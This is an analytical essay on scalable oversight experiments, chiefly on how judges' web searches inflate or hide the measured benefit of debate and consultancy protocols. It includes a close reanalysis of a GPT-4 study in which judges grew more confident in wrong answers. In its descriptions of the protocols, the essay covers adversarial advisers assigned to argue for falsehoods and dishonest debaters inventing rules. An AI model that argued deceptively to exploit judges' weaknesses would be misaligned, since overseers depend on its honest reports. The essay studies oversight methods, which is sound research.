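# Web search by human judges in scalable oversight experiments

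## What is a scalable oversight experiment, and where does web search enter it?

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks where the systems know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. To test a method, researchers give a person (the judge) a question the person cannot answer alone, an AI system (the overseen model) that may or may not tell the truth about it, and a fixed procedure (the protocol) for finding the truth. The protocol might be a debate between two copies of the model, for example. The researchers then count how often the judge answers correctly. Some studies also let the judge search the web. The judge may then find the answer without supervising the model, in which case the number of correct answers no longer measures supervision.

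Developers need such methods because of how they train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or rank a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind of answer they rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot do this, training rewards answers that merely sound true. They expect the problem to grow as models become more capable, because subtle mistakes, deceptive arguments and selective use of evidence become harder to spot. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A reader who does not understand the science cannot give useful feedback on the report.

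### Sandwiching

A remedy is hard to test when nobody can tell whether the model is right, because the judge's answers can't be checked either. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a method called sandwiching that can be used before models overtake every expert. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then look for a way to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. In her examples, people who cannot program supervise a coding model, people who know little physics supervise a model that answers physics questions, and people who barely know French supervise a model that translates between English and French. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, had already argued for testing alignment methods on human subjects, because only experiments could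 settle how human reasoning and bias would affect those methods.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, worked the proposal out as an experimental design:

1. Researchers pick a task on which the model beats typical people but falls short of experts.
2. Non-expert judges work with the model. It has most of the knowledge that the task requires but does not reliably give it, and the judges carry on until they believe that they are getting good answers out of it.
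3. Experts, who have stayed out of the process until now, check how well the judges did.
4. The researchers revise the protocol and run the cycle again, until they can say whether protocols of this type work and how badly they fail when they fail.

Researchers hope for a protocol reliable enough that judges succeed on the first attempt, with no expert to correct them. If it lets novices perform as well as experts, there is some reason to think it would also let experts supervise a model that outperforms them.

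Few studies bring in experts at the end. Bowman and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from existing datasets and scored their judges against the stored answers, and most of the debate experiments that followed did the same. This is cheaper and quicker than using experts, and it means that each question has a fixed answer, which may be written down elsewhere. Bowman and colleagues remark that questions like theirs are "reasonably common on the web". They were concerned that the model's training data had included similar questions, but having such questions on the web also helps a judge with a search engine.

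### No help from the experts

One condition of the design bears directly on web search. While the judges work with the model, they may not use any help or input from the experts, "including preexisting written materials". Bowman and colleagues illustrate this with a case from Cotra's post, the question of whether a group of non-clinicians could get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice without involving a clinician or consulting the medical literature at any point.

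Under that condition, opening a medical textbook is as much a breach as phoning a doctor, because doctors wrote the textbook. Experts also wrote much of the web. Clinicians write hospital pages on symptoms, lawyers write guides to contract law, and teachers post worked answers to exam questions. A judge who searches for a list of symptoms is therefore getting expert help.

The condition exists because the experiment stands in for the case that worries researchers, in which the model knows things that no expert has worked out or written down, so judges have nothing to look up. A protocol that succeeds only because expert knowledge leaks in would fail in that case. In the discussion under her post, Cotra endorsed a reader's demand that the experts be "completely and totally absent from the training process". She makes a related argument in her appendix that if researchers take care not to build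 the experts' expertise into the judges' tools, and the same tools work across several domains and for judges of differing ability, then the tools have a fair chance of still working once models surpass the best humans.

Even so, the founding texts do not clearly separate permitted help from forbidden help. Cotra lists training models to fetch and summarize relevant papers as one way to help non-experts, and she allows the non-expert in the translation example a dictionary, although experts write both papers and dictionaries. Bowman and colleagues state the ban on written materials, but a few pages later they say that sandwiching places no limit on how participants interact with the model "and potentially additional outside resources". Researchers can therefore cite these two works either to allow judges to search or to forbid it.

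### Debate, consultancy and open consultancy

Three protocols recur in this literature, and a single question can show how they differ. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) asked people to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, an artificial language. The two candidates differ in one word. One uses *klaku* (to weep), and the other uses *krixa* (to scream or cry out). The *klaku* version is therefore right, though hardly any judge would know that beforehand.

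In a **debate**, two debaters argue for opposing answers before the judge, and each can attack what the other says. Here, one defends *klaku* and the other *krixa*. If the second debater claims that *krixa* covers every kind of crying, the first can reply that it means crying out and has nothing to do with tears. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the protocol in 2018. It rests on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so telling the truth is a debater's best way to win.

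**Consultancy** has one adviser and no opponent. A coin toss decides whether the adviser must argue for *klaku* or for *krixa*, and the judge can question the adviser before deciding. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate. They had the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time to imitate the worst that RLHF might produce, an adviser that argues as readily for a falsehood as for the truth. The coin toss also keeps the comparison with debate fair, because believing every adviser gives a judge 50% accuracy, the same as guessing in a debate.

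In **open consultancy**, the model picks the answer it prefers and argues for it. Recchia and colleagues used this protocol. On the Lojban question, their model, a version of GPT-4, chose *klaku* and explained that *krixa* would mean screaming. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) credit the term to Roger in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Roger's version also trains the model to win the judge's agreement, a step that both later studies leave out. Open consultancy is the protocol closest to how people ordinarily use a chatbot. It also rewards blind trust, since a judge who always agrees with the model gets the same score as the model, which was 75% on the questions that Recchia and colleagues chose.

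### Three things a judge can do with the web

Suppose the judge of the Lojban question also has a browser. The browser's effect on the experiment depends on how the judge uses it.

The judge might ignore the model, look up "cry" in an English–Lojban dictionary and find *klaku*. This is answer lookup, in which the judge finds the answer in an outside source without evaluating anything the model said, so the score would be the same if the judge had never seen the model's argument.

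Or the judge might read the argument first, notice that it depends entirely on the statement that *krixa* means "to scream", and look up that word. This is claim checking, which means using an outside source to test a particular statement by the model. Recchia and colleagues gave one of their two groups an AI-generated list of such checks for each question. The list for this question started with the exact meanings of *klaku* and *krixa*.

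The judge may also paste the whole question into a search engine and read the AI-written answer that many search engines now show above the links. The judge then has the opinions of two models and has checked neither. If the second model is reliable enough to settle the question, the judge didn't need to supervise the first, but if it is unreliable, an unsupervised AI system has replaced the expert. Recchia and colleagues told their participants not to use ChatGPT or any other generative AI.

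An oversight study aims to measure how well judges evaluate a model with the protocol's help, and of these uses of web search, only claim checking is part of that evaluation. Some versions of debate depend on claim checking. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes debaters who must support their factual claims with evidence, such as links to scientific papers or code that the judge can run. When judges look up the answer instead, the study mostly measures how well they search and what the web contains.

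It can be hard for an observer to tell whether a judge is searching for the answer or testing the model's claim. A judge could look up *klaku* in a dictionary for either purpose, and the browser history would be the same. When a question depends on a single fact, checking the decisive claim amounts to finding the answer. The two uses differ when the argument has more steps. A judge who reads a model's case for enforcing a contract can confirm online that the legal rule it cites exists, but still has to work out whether the model has applied that rule correctly.

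### What a study can let its judges read

Researchers control much of this through the access rule, which sets what a judge may consult. The strictest rule allows **no outside sources**. Bowman and colleagues applied it to the people who answered their questions without the model, and explicitly banned web search. The rule is consistent with the ban on expert help, but it prevents judges from checking claims as well as looking up answers. A judge working with a model under this rule can catch a false statement only by using background knowledge or noticing that the model contradicts itself.

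A second possibility is **selected evidence only**, where the judge sees only the parts of a source that the debaters or the adviser choose to reveal. Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw short quotations that the software verified as genuine, at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a similar setup and told judges to trust only the quotations that a tool had matched to the text. Researchers call this an information asymmetry because the debaters have a source that the judge is not allowed to read.

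This arrangement lets the judge check claims against real evidence without being able to look up the answer, as long as the judge stays offline. The stories are on the web, so Bowman's group had to block internet access, "which is not the setting we ultimately want to be in". Kenton and colleagues object that the gap is also artificial because advanced models will probably surpass people in reasoning, mathematics and creativity as well as in what they have read. We can learn little about those other differences from an experiment that only hides a text.

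Researchers can also provide **a logged search box**. In two pilots at New York University, described in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, people with no programming experience judged arguments about what a piece of code would output, with a Bing search box built into the experiment. The researchers included it because a dishonest debater could otherwise invent rules for the programming language and apply them consistently. The log let them count searches (in the first pilot, an average of 1.6 per debate and 2.3 per consultancy) and read what the judges had typed. Each pilot had only five judges.

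The loosest rule lets participants search **the open web**. Recchia and colleagues asked 106 freelancers to spend about 20 minutes researching each question online while recording their screens. The researchers adapted existing questions or had an expert write new ones, so that searching for a question word for word would not turn up its answer. But a participant could still find both Lojban words in a dictionary.

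As judges' access widens from selected quotations to the open web, they can check more of the model's claims, but they can also more easily find the answer without the model. No access rule so far allows such checking without also making it somewhat easier to bypass the model. When judges who can search the web reach the right answer, how much of their success comes from evaluating the model, and how much from finding the answer themselves?

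## How can judges score higher without getting better at evaluating the model?

Simple algebra shows how much of a judge's score can come from searching. Suppose a judge with a browser answers a set of questions. Let *f* be the share whose answers the judge can find online in the time allowed, and let *a* be the judge's accuracy on those questions, which is below 100% because people misread pages and land on wrong ones. On the remaining questions, the judge's accuracy is *g* without the protocol and *p* with it. Researchers want to know *p* − *g*, the improvement from the protocol when the judge has only the model's output to go on.

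For real questions, findability is a matter of degree. It is the chance that a judge with web access and a set amount of time, but without the model, finds the correct answer. Treating it as all or nothing simplifies the arithmetic without changing the argument.

Accuracy then comes to:

- with search alone: *fa* + (1 − *f*)*g*
- with search and the protocol: *fa* + (1 − *f*)*p*

The term *fa* appears in both lines, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. The protocol's measured gain is (1 − *f*)(*p* − *g*), which shrinks in proportion to *f*, the share of questions that searching already answers.

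### A worked example

This example uses questions with two options, so guessing gives *g* = 0.5, and assumes *f* = 0.6, *a* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.7. If the findable questions are otherwise like the rest, judges score as follows.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Without the protocol | 50% | 77% |
| With the protocol | 70% | 85% |

The protocol raises judges' scores by 20 points when they cannot search and by 8 when they can. It helps just as much on any question where a judge needs help, but judges who can search need help on fewer questions.

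Researchers might also compare unaided judges who have no browser with assisted judges who do, for example by borrowing their baseline from an earlier offline study. The difference is 35 points, and there is no single correct way to divide it between search and the protocol. If we add search first, it accounts for 27 points (50% to 77%) and the protocol for 8. If we add the protocol first, it accounts for 20 points and search for 15. The separate gains of 27 and 20 points total 12 more than the combined gain, because on some questions either search or the protocol would have been enough. A researcher could average the two orders and credit the protocol with 14 points, but that is only a convention.

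Lookup contamination is the part of a judge's measured success that comes from looking up answers but is credited to the protocol. If someone credits the protocol with all 35 points, between 15 and 27 of them are contamination, depending on whether the protocol or lookup is counted first. With a worthless protocol (*p* = *g*), the same comparison would still show a gain of 27 points, all from contamination. Giving both groups a browser removes lookups from the gain but not from the score, so a report that "judges using the protocol reached 85%" includes 57 points that the judges earned by looking up answers.

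*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that comes close to filling in this table with results from real people. Crowdworkers decided whether deliberately tricky claims were true. They were right 59% of the time unaided, 73% with ten retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs and 74% with an explanation by ChatGPT. Workers who had both the paragraphs and the explanation were right 87% of the time when the explanation was right and 43% when it was wrong. Since 78% of the explanations were right, their overall accuracy was about 77%. The explanation raised accuracy by 15 points by itself, but by only about 4 when added to the paragraphs.

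We would expect the overlap from the algebra, but the experiment is weak evidence for its size. Each condition had only 16 people, so a difference of 4 points could easily be chance. The workers also didn't do any searching, since software picked the paragraphs. ChatGPT wrote its explanations from those same paragraphs, so some of the overlap comes from the experiment's design.

### Looking it up or deferring

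So far *p* could stand for any way of using the model's output, including agreeing with it. Suppose a judge who cannot evaluate the model always searches for the answer, gives it if the search succeeds, and otherwise gives the model's answer.

Suppose each question has four options, so a guess is right 25% of the time, and let *f* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.95. The model is right on 57% of the questions.

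- The judge with search alone scores 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 53%.
- The model alone scores 57%.
- The pair scores 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.57 = 72%.

The pair scores 19 points higher than the judge alone and 15 points higher than the model alone, although the judge never read an argument or checked a claim. The judge only had to know whether the search had succeeded.

This works whenever the model is more accurate than the judge's guesses (*g*) but less accurate than the judge's successful searches (*a*). Sandwiching experiments nearly guarantee this, because the model has to beat unaided judges but not experts, and a judge who has found the right page written by an expert can answer almost as well as the expert. In a sandwiching experiment with a browser, we should therefore expect the judge and model together to outperform either one alone, even if the judge has no skill at cooperating with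 the model.

Judges can get answers from memory as well as from the web. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, judges and the model each scored 57% alone on four-option exam questions, and judges working with the model scored 75%. If the judges knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest, they would have scored 57% alone. If they had deferred to the model instead of guessing, they would have scored about 76%. The close match does not prove that the judges did this, but Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that a strategy of this kind probably contributed to the result.

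Deferring also stops helping as models improve. The pair's advantage over the model alone is *f* times the difference between *a* and the model's accuracy, so it disappears once the model alone is as accurate as the judge is when searching. Whatever the model's accuracy, the judge accepts every mistake it makes on questions the judge cannot look up.

How much deferring to the model distorts a study depends on the protocol. Deferring is no better than guessing in consultancy, because of the coin toss, but it can be better in open consultancy. With the earlier two-option numbers and a model that is right 75% of the time, a judge who looks up what they can and defers on the rest scores 87%. That is 10 points above search alone, whereas the protocol that actually improved evaluation gained only 8.

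In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced a similar effect. They had people and an AI rater separately research online whether sentences written by an AI system were accurate. They kept the AI rater's rating wherever its confidence was above a threshold and used the people's majority vote for the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences. The combination was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI rater and 80.6% for the people. The people had not seen the AI rater's ratings, so they cannot have been evaluating them. The improvement is real for anyone who needs accurate labels, but it isn't evidence of whether people can judge an AI system's answers.

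*A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) distinguishes two ways that people and machines can complement each other. In across-instance complementarity, the person does better on some cases and the machine on others. In within-instance complementarity, the two combine what they know on the same case. Researchers in scalable oversight are looking for the within-instance kind, but a team's total score does not show which kind produced it.

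### When the assumptions fail

These calculations make three assumptions, none of which is likely to be exactly true: that questions whose answers can be found by searching are otherwise typical, that the model is as likely to err on them as on other questions, and that the protocol does not change how people search.

**Findable questions may not be typical.** In the worked example, the protocol added 20 points on every kind of question. If it instead added 33 points on findable questions and nothing on the rest, judges without search would still gain 20 points on average, but judges with search would gain nothing. If it added 50 points on unfindable questions only, both groups would gain 20 points. The 8-point gain with search is therefore only one possibility between 0 and 20, and researchers cannot recover the gain without search by dividing the gain with search by 1 − *f*. Debate plausibly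 helps most when a dispute depends on a plain fact, and plain facts are also the easiest to look up. In that case, searching would hide more of debate's value than the formula suggests.

**The model may already be right on the questions that search can answer.** Language models learn largely from text on the web, so they tend to get a question right when many pages answer it. If the model in the four-option example is right on 75% of the findable questions, its overall 57% implies only 45% on the others, and the pair scores 65% instead of 72%. If it matches the judge's 95% on the findable questions, the pair scores 57%, the same as the model alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a related result: the more the person's information overlaps with the AI's, the narrower the range of AI ability in which the team can beat both. Si and colleagues found that ChatGPT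 was right on 80% of claims when the retrieved paragraphs held all the necessary evidence and on 68% when they did not, though the difference is partly because ChatGPT was working from those paragraphs.

On questions about recent events, the judge may instead find what the model lacks, because the web covers events after the model's training. If the model is right on only 30% of the questions whose answers the judge can find and 75% of the rest, the judge and model together reach 83% accuracy, again without the judge evaluating the model's answers.

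**The protocol may change how people search.** This is the most serious of the three failures, because it can create a gain even when the protocol doesn't improve evaluation. It can also reduce a real gain, since judges who have to read a debate have less time to search. If that lowers *f* from 0.6 to 0.5 in the two-option example, the protocol's gain drops from 8 points to 5.5.

The larger worry is that the model's output supplies the search terms. A judge deciding whether a spoken promise counts when the written contract leaves it out may not know that lawyers call the relevant rule the "parol evidence rule." If the model mentions the term in its argument, the judge can search for it and find a guide that settles the question. This can happen even if the model argues for the wrong side and the judge ignores its reasoning.

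Write *f*′ for the share of questions that judges can look up once they have seen the model's output. The protocol's gain over search alone becomes

(*f*′ − *f*)(*a* − *g*) + (1 − *f*′)(*p* − *g*).

The part before the plus sign comes entirely from lookup, and it is positive even when *p* = *g*. If search terms from the model's output raise the findable share from 0.6 to 0.8, judges' scores rise from 77% to 86% even when the protocol doesn't help them evaluate the model. This 9-point gain is larger than the 8-point gain from the protocol that works. Comparing assisted judges with a search-only group (judges who have the web but never see the model's output) does not expose the problem, because that group never gets the search terms.

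In Bowman and colleagues' reading task, judges had five minutes with a long story and scanned it for distinctive words the model had used, such as "radium gun". They were checking the model's interpretation, but a passage that confirms or refutes an interpretation often answers the question too. Recchia and colleagues gave one group of judges AI-generated checks that also amount to search leads, although the experts they consulted thought only about 40% of the checks were likely to help a non-expert.

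Jain and colleagues provide the clearest case. They tested nine versions of an AI assistant with people checking facts, and looked at the sentences on which the AI was least sure. Only one version raised accuracy significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed search results and quotations from web pages but left out the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, so it helped people by making evidence easier to find. That is a good way to help with fact-checking, which mostly consists of finding evidence, but it depends on somebody having published the evidence. The gain also disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with more practised raters.

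Search terms taken from a model can also mislead judges. In the first of five experiments in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023), people encouraged to search online before judging a false news article were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate it as true. One explanation is that low-quality articles use distinctive phrases, and searching for those phrases brings up other pages that repeat the story. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) describes a related problem in which people's existing beliefs shape their search terms, and search engines return narrow results for those terms.

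Neither paper is about overseeing AI systems, so I am guessing that a model's claims would work the same way. If they did, *a* would fall. Suppose the model's vocabulary raises the findable share to 0.8 but leads judges to worse pages, so that their accuracy on those questions drops to 75%. The worthless protocol then scores 70%, 7 points below search alone. The same protocol could appear to help by 9 points or hurt by 7, depending on where the search terms lead, without changing how well judges evaluate the model.

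### Why random assignment does not remove the problem

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in search skill. If one group then does better by more than chance would explain, the protocol caused the difference, but the experiment does not show how. In the example where the model supplies the search terms, the protocol causes the 9-point gain, and a perfectly randomised study would detect it.

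*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats internal validity (whether the treatment caused the difference in scores) and construct validity (whether the scores measure the intended ability) as separate requirements. Randomisation helps only with internal validity. The guidelines list participants' use of web search or other tools alongside the one under study as a threat to construct validity, because it makes it impossible to attribute the result to that tool.

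The guidelines also warn against control groups that differ from the treatment group in more than the treatment. Randomised studies can have this flaw too. If researchers randomly assign people either to work unaided or to use both the protocol and a browser, they will get a sound estimate of the 35-point difference but won't know how much of it is due to the protocol.

### How search hides a useful protocol

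Most of these distortions make a protocol look better than it is, but search can also make a good protocol look useless. If judges can find 90% of the answers by searching, a protocol that would otherwise raise their scores by 20 points raises them by only 2.

Small gains are also harder to detect. Telling 77% from 85% takes about four times as many answers as telling 50% from 70%, so a study large enough for the offline comparison could easily be too small to detect the effect once judges have a browser. The randomised-trial guidelines call the general problem a ceiling effect, where people who already do a task almost perfectly cannot show much improvement.

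The value of *f* also changes from year to year. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risks from AI, warns that AI output in search results may give even a control group with ordinary internet access some help from AI. It suggests barring control participants from certain search engines or websites. In an oversight study, AI-written search results would raise the search-only group's score and shrink the protocol's gain, so two teams could test the same protocol on the same questions a few years apart and disagree about whether it works.

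A finding of no gain among judges who can search is therefore ambiguous, but the score of a search-only group helps to interpret it. If that group already scores close to 95%, the protocol had almost no room to raise scores, and the study provides little evidence about whether the protocol works. If the group scores 77% and assisted judges do no better, either the protocol did not improve evaluation, or it did but left judges less time to search, which cancelled out the gain.

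## Does a judge who can search the web gain anything from the model?

To find out what a model adds for judges who can search, researchers need scores on the same questions for the model alone, people with only the web, and people with both. In Study 2 of *Confirmation bias*, by Recchia and colleagues, the model scored 75%, people with only the web 73%, and people with both 74%. On these averages, judges with the web gained almost nothing from seeing the model's answers. However, the 73% comes from only ten people, who were not part of the randomised comparison.

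### How the experiment worked

The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, each of whom had already completed a short version of the task. Over several weeks, each freelancer answered 48 questions with two options, 12 each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For every question, participants went through the same steps:

1. They moved a slider to show how probable they thought each option was.
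2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then moved the slider again.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, recording their screens, and moved the slider a last time.

An answer counted as correct if the participant's final probability for the right option was above 50%, and as half correct if it was exactly 50%. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. A random half of the participants also received the AI-written checks mentioned earlier, six per answer, which the researchers called guidelines.

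The instructions banned generative AI but otherwise let participants use "whatever approach you think would work best". They could search for the answer directly. They could also look into concepts from the question or the model's answer, which allowed them to check the model's claims.

The researchers tried to stop participants from finding the questions online. They took the law questions from a preparation book for the US bar exam and the surgery questions from a textbook, kept the correct option and one wrong one, then changed the wording and added irrelevant details. Experts checked that each question still had a clear answer, and the team confirmed that a Google search for the new version did not return the original. For Lojban, one expert wrote new questions and another checked them.

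After these steps, participants could no longer find the book's solution by pasting in a question, but they could still look up the information needed to answer it. For a contract question, for example, the legal rule that settles it was still on many websites.

The researchers also chose the questions so that GPT-4 was right on exactly nine of the 12 in each field, so they set the model's 75% accuracy themselves. If they had chosen more questions that GPT-4 got wrong, it would have scored below the people who had only the web.

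### Looking up two Lojban words

The funeral question, which depends on the difference between *klaku* and *krixa*, shows how much a judge could find without the model. In a screen recording that Recchia and colleagues reproduce in part as text, a participant set a 20-minute timer, typed "lojban klaku krixa" into Google and got dictionary pages for both words. The results page already defined *krixa* as crying out, yelling or howling.

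Both search terms appear in the question, so a judge can find them without GPT-4's help. The dictionary that came up first, vlasisku, also has a page (*gismu*) listing many root words with English definitions, which a judge can use to work through a short sentence. But looking up a word does not always settle what a sentence means. For example, the *krixa* entry also describes the subject as "a crier", which a hurried reader could take as support for the wrong translation.

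The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to include only questions that would help someone choose between the two translations. In the guidelines for this question, the first two, on the meanings of *klaku* and *krixa*, were useful. The third and fourth concerned phrases that appear in both translations, so no answer to them could favour either one. The fifth was whether a better translation existed, which did not help with the choice either.

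The experts had a low opinion of the guidelines for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, where good checks mattered most. They found ten of the 18 surgery guidelines helpful, the best result for any subject, and four of the 18 Lojban guidelines, the worst. Recchia and colleagues report in the 2026 conference version of the paper that even among the guidelines GPT-4 had labelled high priority, experts considered only 55% helpful on average.

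### Three nearly equal scores

| | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | – | 75% | – |
| Web only | 10 | 73% | 12 points |
| Web and model's answer | about 53 | 74% | 4 points |
| Web, model's answer and guidelines | about 53 | 73% | 6 points |

The trial was designed to test the guidelines, and its results on them are fairly conclusive. The difference between the two randomised groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19), and the groups were large enough to make a benefit of more than about one percentage point unlikely.

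The comparison with the search-only group is much less precise. With only ten people and such varied scores, a 95% confidence interval for the effect of seeing the model's answer runs from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 10. A 10-point gain in accuracy would be impressive for an offline protocol, and this experiment cannot rule out that GPT-4's answers helped that much. The ten were also recruited separately, so they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation. The researchers added this group after registering the study, and they call its results exploratory. The conference version leaves the group out, though its other main figures are unchanged.

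Scores within the group varied widely. Its two best members answered 43 and 42 of the 48 questions correctly, more than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers. Two others got 24, the average expected from guessing, and 28, which put them both below 98% of the 106.

If the ten were a random sample of all 116 participants and the model's answers changed nobody's score, the two top scores would both fall in that group less than 1% of the time. But the group was not random and the pattern was noticed after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests. Still, it raises the possibility that the model's answers helped weak researchers and held back strong ones. Recchia and colleagues similarly suggest that individual differences may determine whether AI assistance helps or harms.

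The narrow spread of scores among people who saw GPT-4's answers is consistent with heavy deference to the model. Anyone who always agreed with GPT-4 would get 36 questions right, so heavy deference would cluster scores around that number. The standard deviation was only about two questions in the group without guidelines, compared with almost six in the search-only group. This clustering does not prove that people ignored their research, because they might have deferred only when they found nothing useful.

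### What equal averages can hide

The arithmetic from the previous section gives a rough estimate of what the judges could have scored. Suppose that people in the search-only group were right 95% of the time when they found an answer and guessed otherwise. To score 73%, they must have found answers to about half of the questions. Judges with both the web and the model scored 74%, but they would have scored about 85% if they had searched equally well and deferred to GPT-4 when they found no answer, assuming GPT-4 was equally accurate whether or not they found one.

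One explanation is that GPT-4 could already answer most of the questions whose answers judges could find on the web. If it was right on 95% of those, it must have been right on only about 54% of the others, and judges who looked up answers when they could and deferred to the model otherwise would have scored just 75%. Another explanation is that the judges trusted the model even when they could have found a better answer. Both explanations predict roughly the observed score.

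Groups of judges with the same average score can also differ greatly in how well they catch errors. Judges who were right on 95% of the questions that GPT-4 got right, but on only 11% of those it got wrong, would average 74%, as would judges who were right on 85% and 41%. The second group would be far more useful as overseers because they would catch almost four times as many of the model's mistakes, though they would also reject more good answers. A search-only group that was right about 73% of the time on both kinds of question would have almost the same average.

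The paper plots accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers in the two randomised groups. The guidelines made no significant difference to how often judges were right when the model was wrong. But the paper does not give the same breakdown for the search-only group, which is needed to tell whether seeing a wrong answer made people worse at finding the right one.

Screen recordings could help here, since they show what people searched for and when they changed their minds. Recchia and colleagues instead turned 72 recordings by the two best performers into text and trained GPT-4o on them, hoping it would learn to generate similar research and use it to answer questions. On 362 other questions, this approach did no better than asking GPT-4o directly. The text records distinguish only between navigating to a page and reading one, and the paper does not report how often participants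 looked up an answer, checked a claim or broke the rules.

The team also tried automating claim checking. Software split an AI system's answer into individual facts, checked each one with Google searches and gave the results to the AI for a final verdict. This did not improve on direct questioning either. Checking facts one by one would not catch an argument that misapplies a correct legal rule.

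### Why a before-and-after comparison would mislead

The first slider setting measured what judges believed before they saw the model's answer or went online. Researchers sometimes use this kind of measurement in place of a separate control group. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, recorded judges' prior beliefs and found that consultancy did not improve their accuracy, which went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

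That baseline accounts for what judges already know, but not for what they could look up. In Study 2, participants without the guidelines gave the correct answer an average probability of roughly 53% at the start and roughly 79% at the end (converted from log-odds, the scale on which the researchers averaged). The search-only group, who never saw the model's answers, ended up with about the same accuracy, so this rise alone doesn't show that the model helped.

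The middle slider setting does not solve the problem. It averaged roughly 63% after participants had read GPT-4's answer but before they went online, so most of the rise came during research. Some of that research may have consisted of checking claims in the model's answer, and some of searches that participants would have done anyway.

The rise in judges' confidence in the correct answer also doesn't prove that research helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4 was right three times out of four, so that confidence would have risen on average even if judges had only come to trust GPT-4 more.

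### More confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues found that, on average, research made judges in both randomised groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Research multiplied judges' odds on the answer by about twice as much when it was right (2.06 times). For example, if research raised a judge's confidence in a wrong answer from 50% to 75%, it would have raised confidence in a right one from 50% to about 86%. So the judges could distinguish right from wrong answers to some extent, but not well enough to lose confidence in the wrong ones.

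Guidelines did not help with this. Judges who had them moved towards wrong answers just as much as the other judges did, and towards right answers slightly less.

The researchers ran the experiment in two waves, of 67 and 39 people, and changed the pay and instructions between them. Everyone earned $17.50 per question. First-wave participants could earn another $100 for explaining their reasoning, while second-wave participants received $15 for each correct answer. The second wave could also stop researching once they were as sure as they could be, or continue past 20 minutes, though few did.

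| | With guidelines | Without guidelines | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Second wave | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |

The guidelines appear to have done slight harm in the first wave but not in the second. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the bonus and the extra time may have encouraged more thorough research and masked the harm, but also note that the second wave was smaller, which made any harm harder to detect. The timer may have mattered too. First-wave participants were supposed to start it before reading the question, so reading six guidelines used up research time, whereas second-wave participants started it afterwards. Because several things changed at once and the researchers did not assign people to waves at random, the experiment cannot show which change made the difference.

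The bonus did not visibly help people without guidelines, who scored 74% in both waves. Second-wave judges also still became more confident in wrong answers after research. Lack of effort therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, unless $15 per answer was too little to change how people worked.

### Is it confirmation bias?

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. In their view, judges expected GPT-4 to be right and became more confident whenever they found support for any of its claims, even if the claim did not settle the question. They caution in the conference version that the bias may be weaker with better protocols or with judges who know the subject.

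The conference version also quotes participants who had grown more confident in a wrong answer. Their explanations suggest several ways this could happen, and not all of them involve looking for confirmation.

One participant who could not work out a legal question leaned towards the model's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". Participants may also have been cautious at the second slider setting because they knew they still had research to do. If they then learned little from it, they might have settled on the model's answer, and their confidence would have risen whether that answer was right or wrong.

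Another participant found nothing that "specifically disputed" the model's answer and concluded that it must be correct. That inference can be reasonable. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and a search finds a contradiction for 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. A judge who finds no contradiction should then raise their confidence from 75% to 82%, though some of these judges will still have a wrong answer.

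But this cannot explain the average result if judges weigh the evidence correctly. In the same example, judges who do find a contradiction should drop to 43%. Averaged over all of the model's wrong answers, confidence should fall from 75% to about 66%. If it rises instead, judges must be giving too much weight to not finding a contradiction. If their searches exposed only 15% of wrong answers, finding no contradiction should raise their confidence by only about one point. People new to surgery or contract law may not realise how few errors their searches find, and they could make this mistake without favouring the model's side.

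The instructions may have contributed to the rise in confidence in wrong answers in the first wave. Participants who finished early had to spend their remaining time checking specific claims in the model's answer. An argument with a wrong conclusion can still contain many true statements, and a judge who confirms several of them may trust the conclusion more. But confidence in wrong answers also rose in the second wave, which did not have this instruction.

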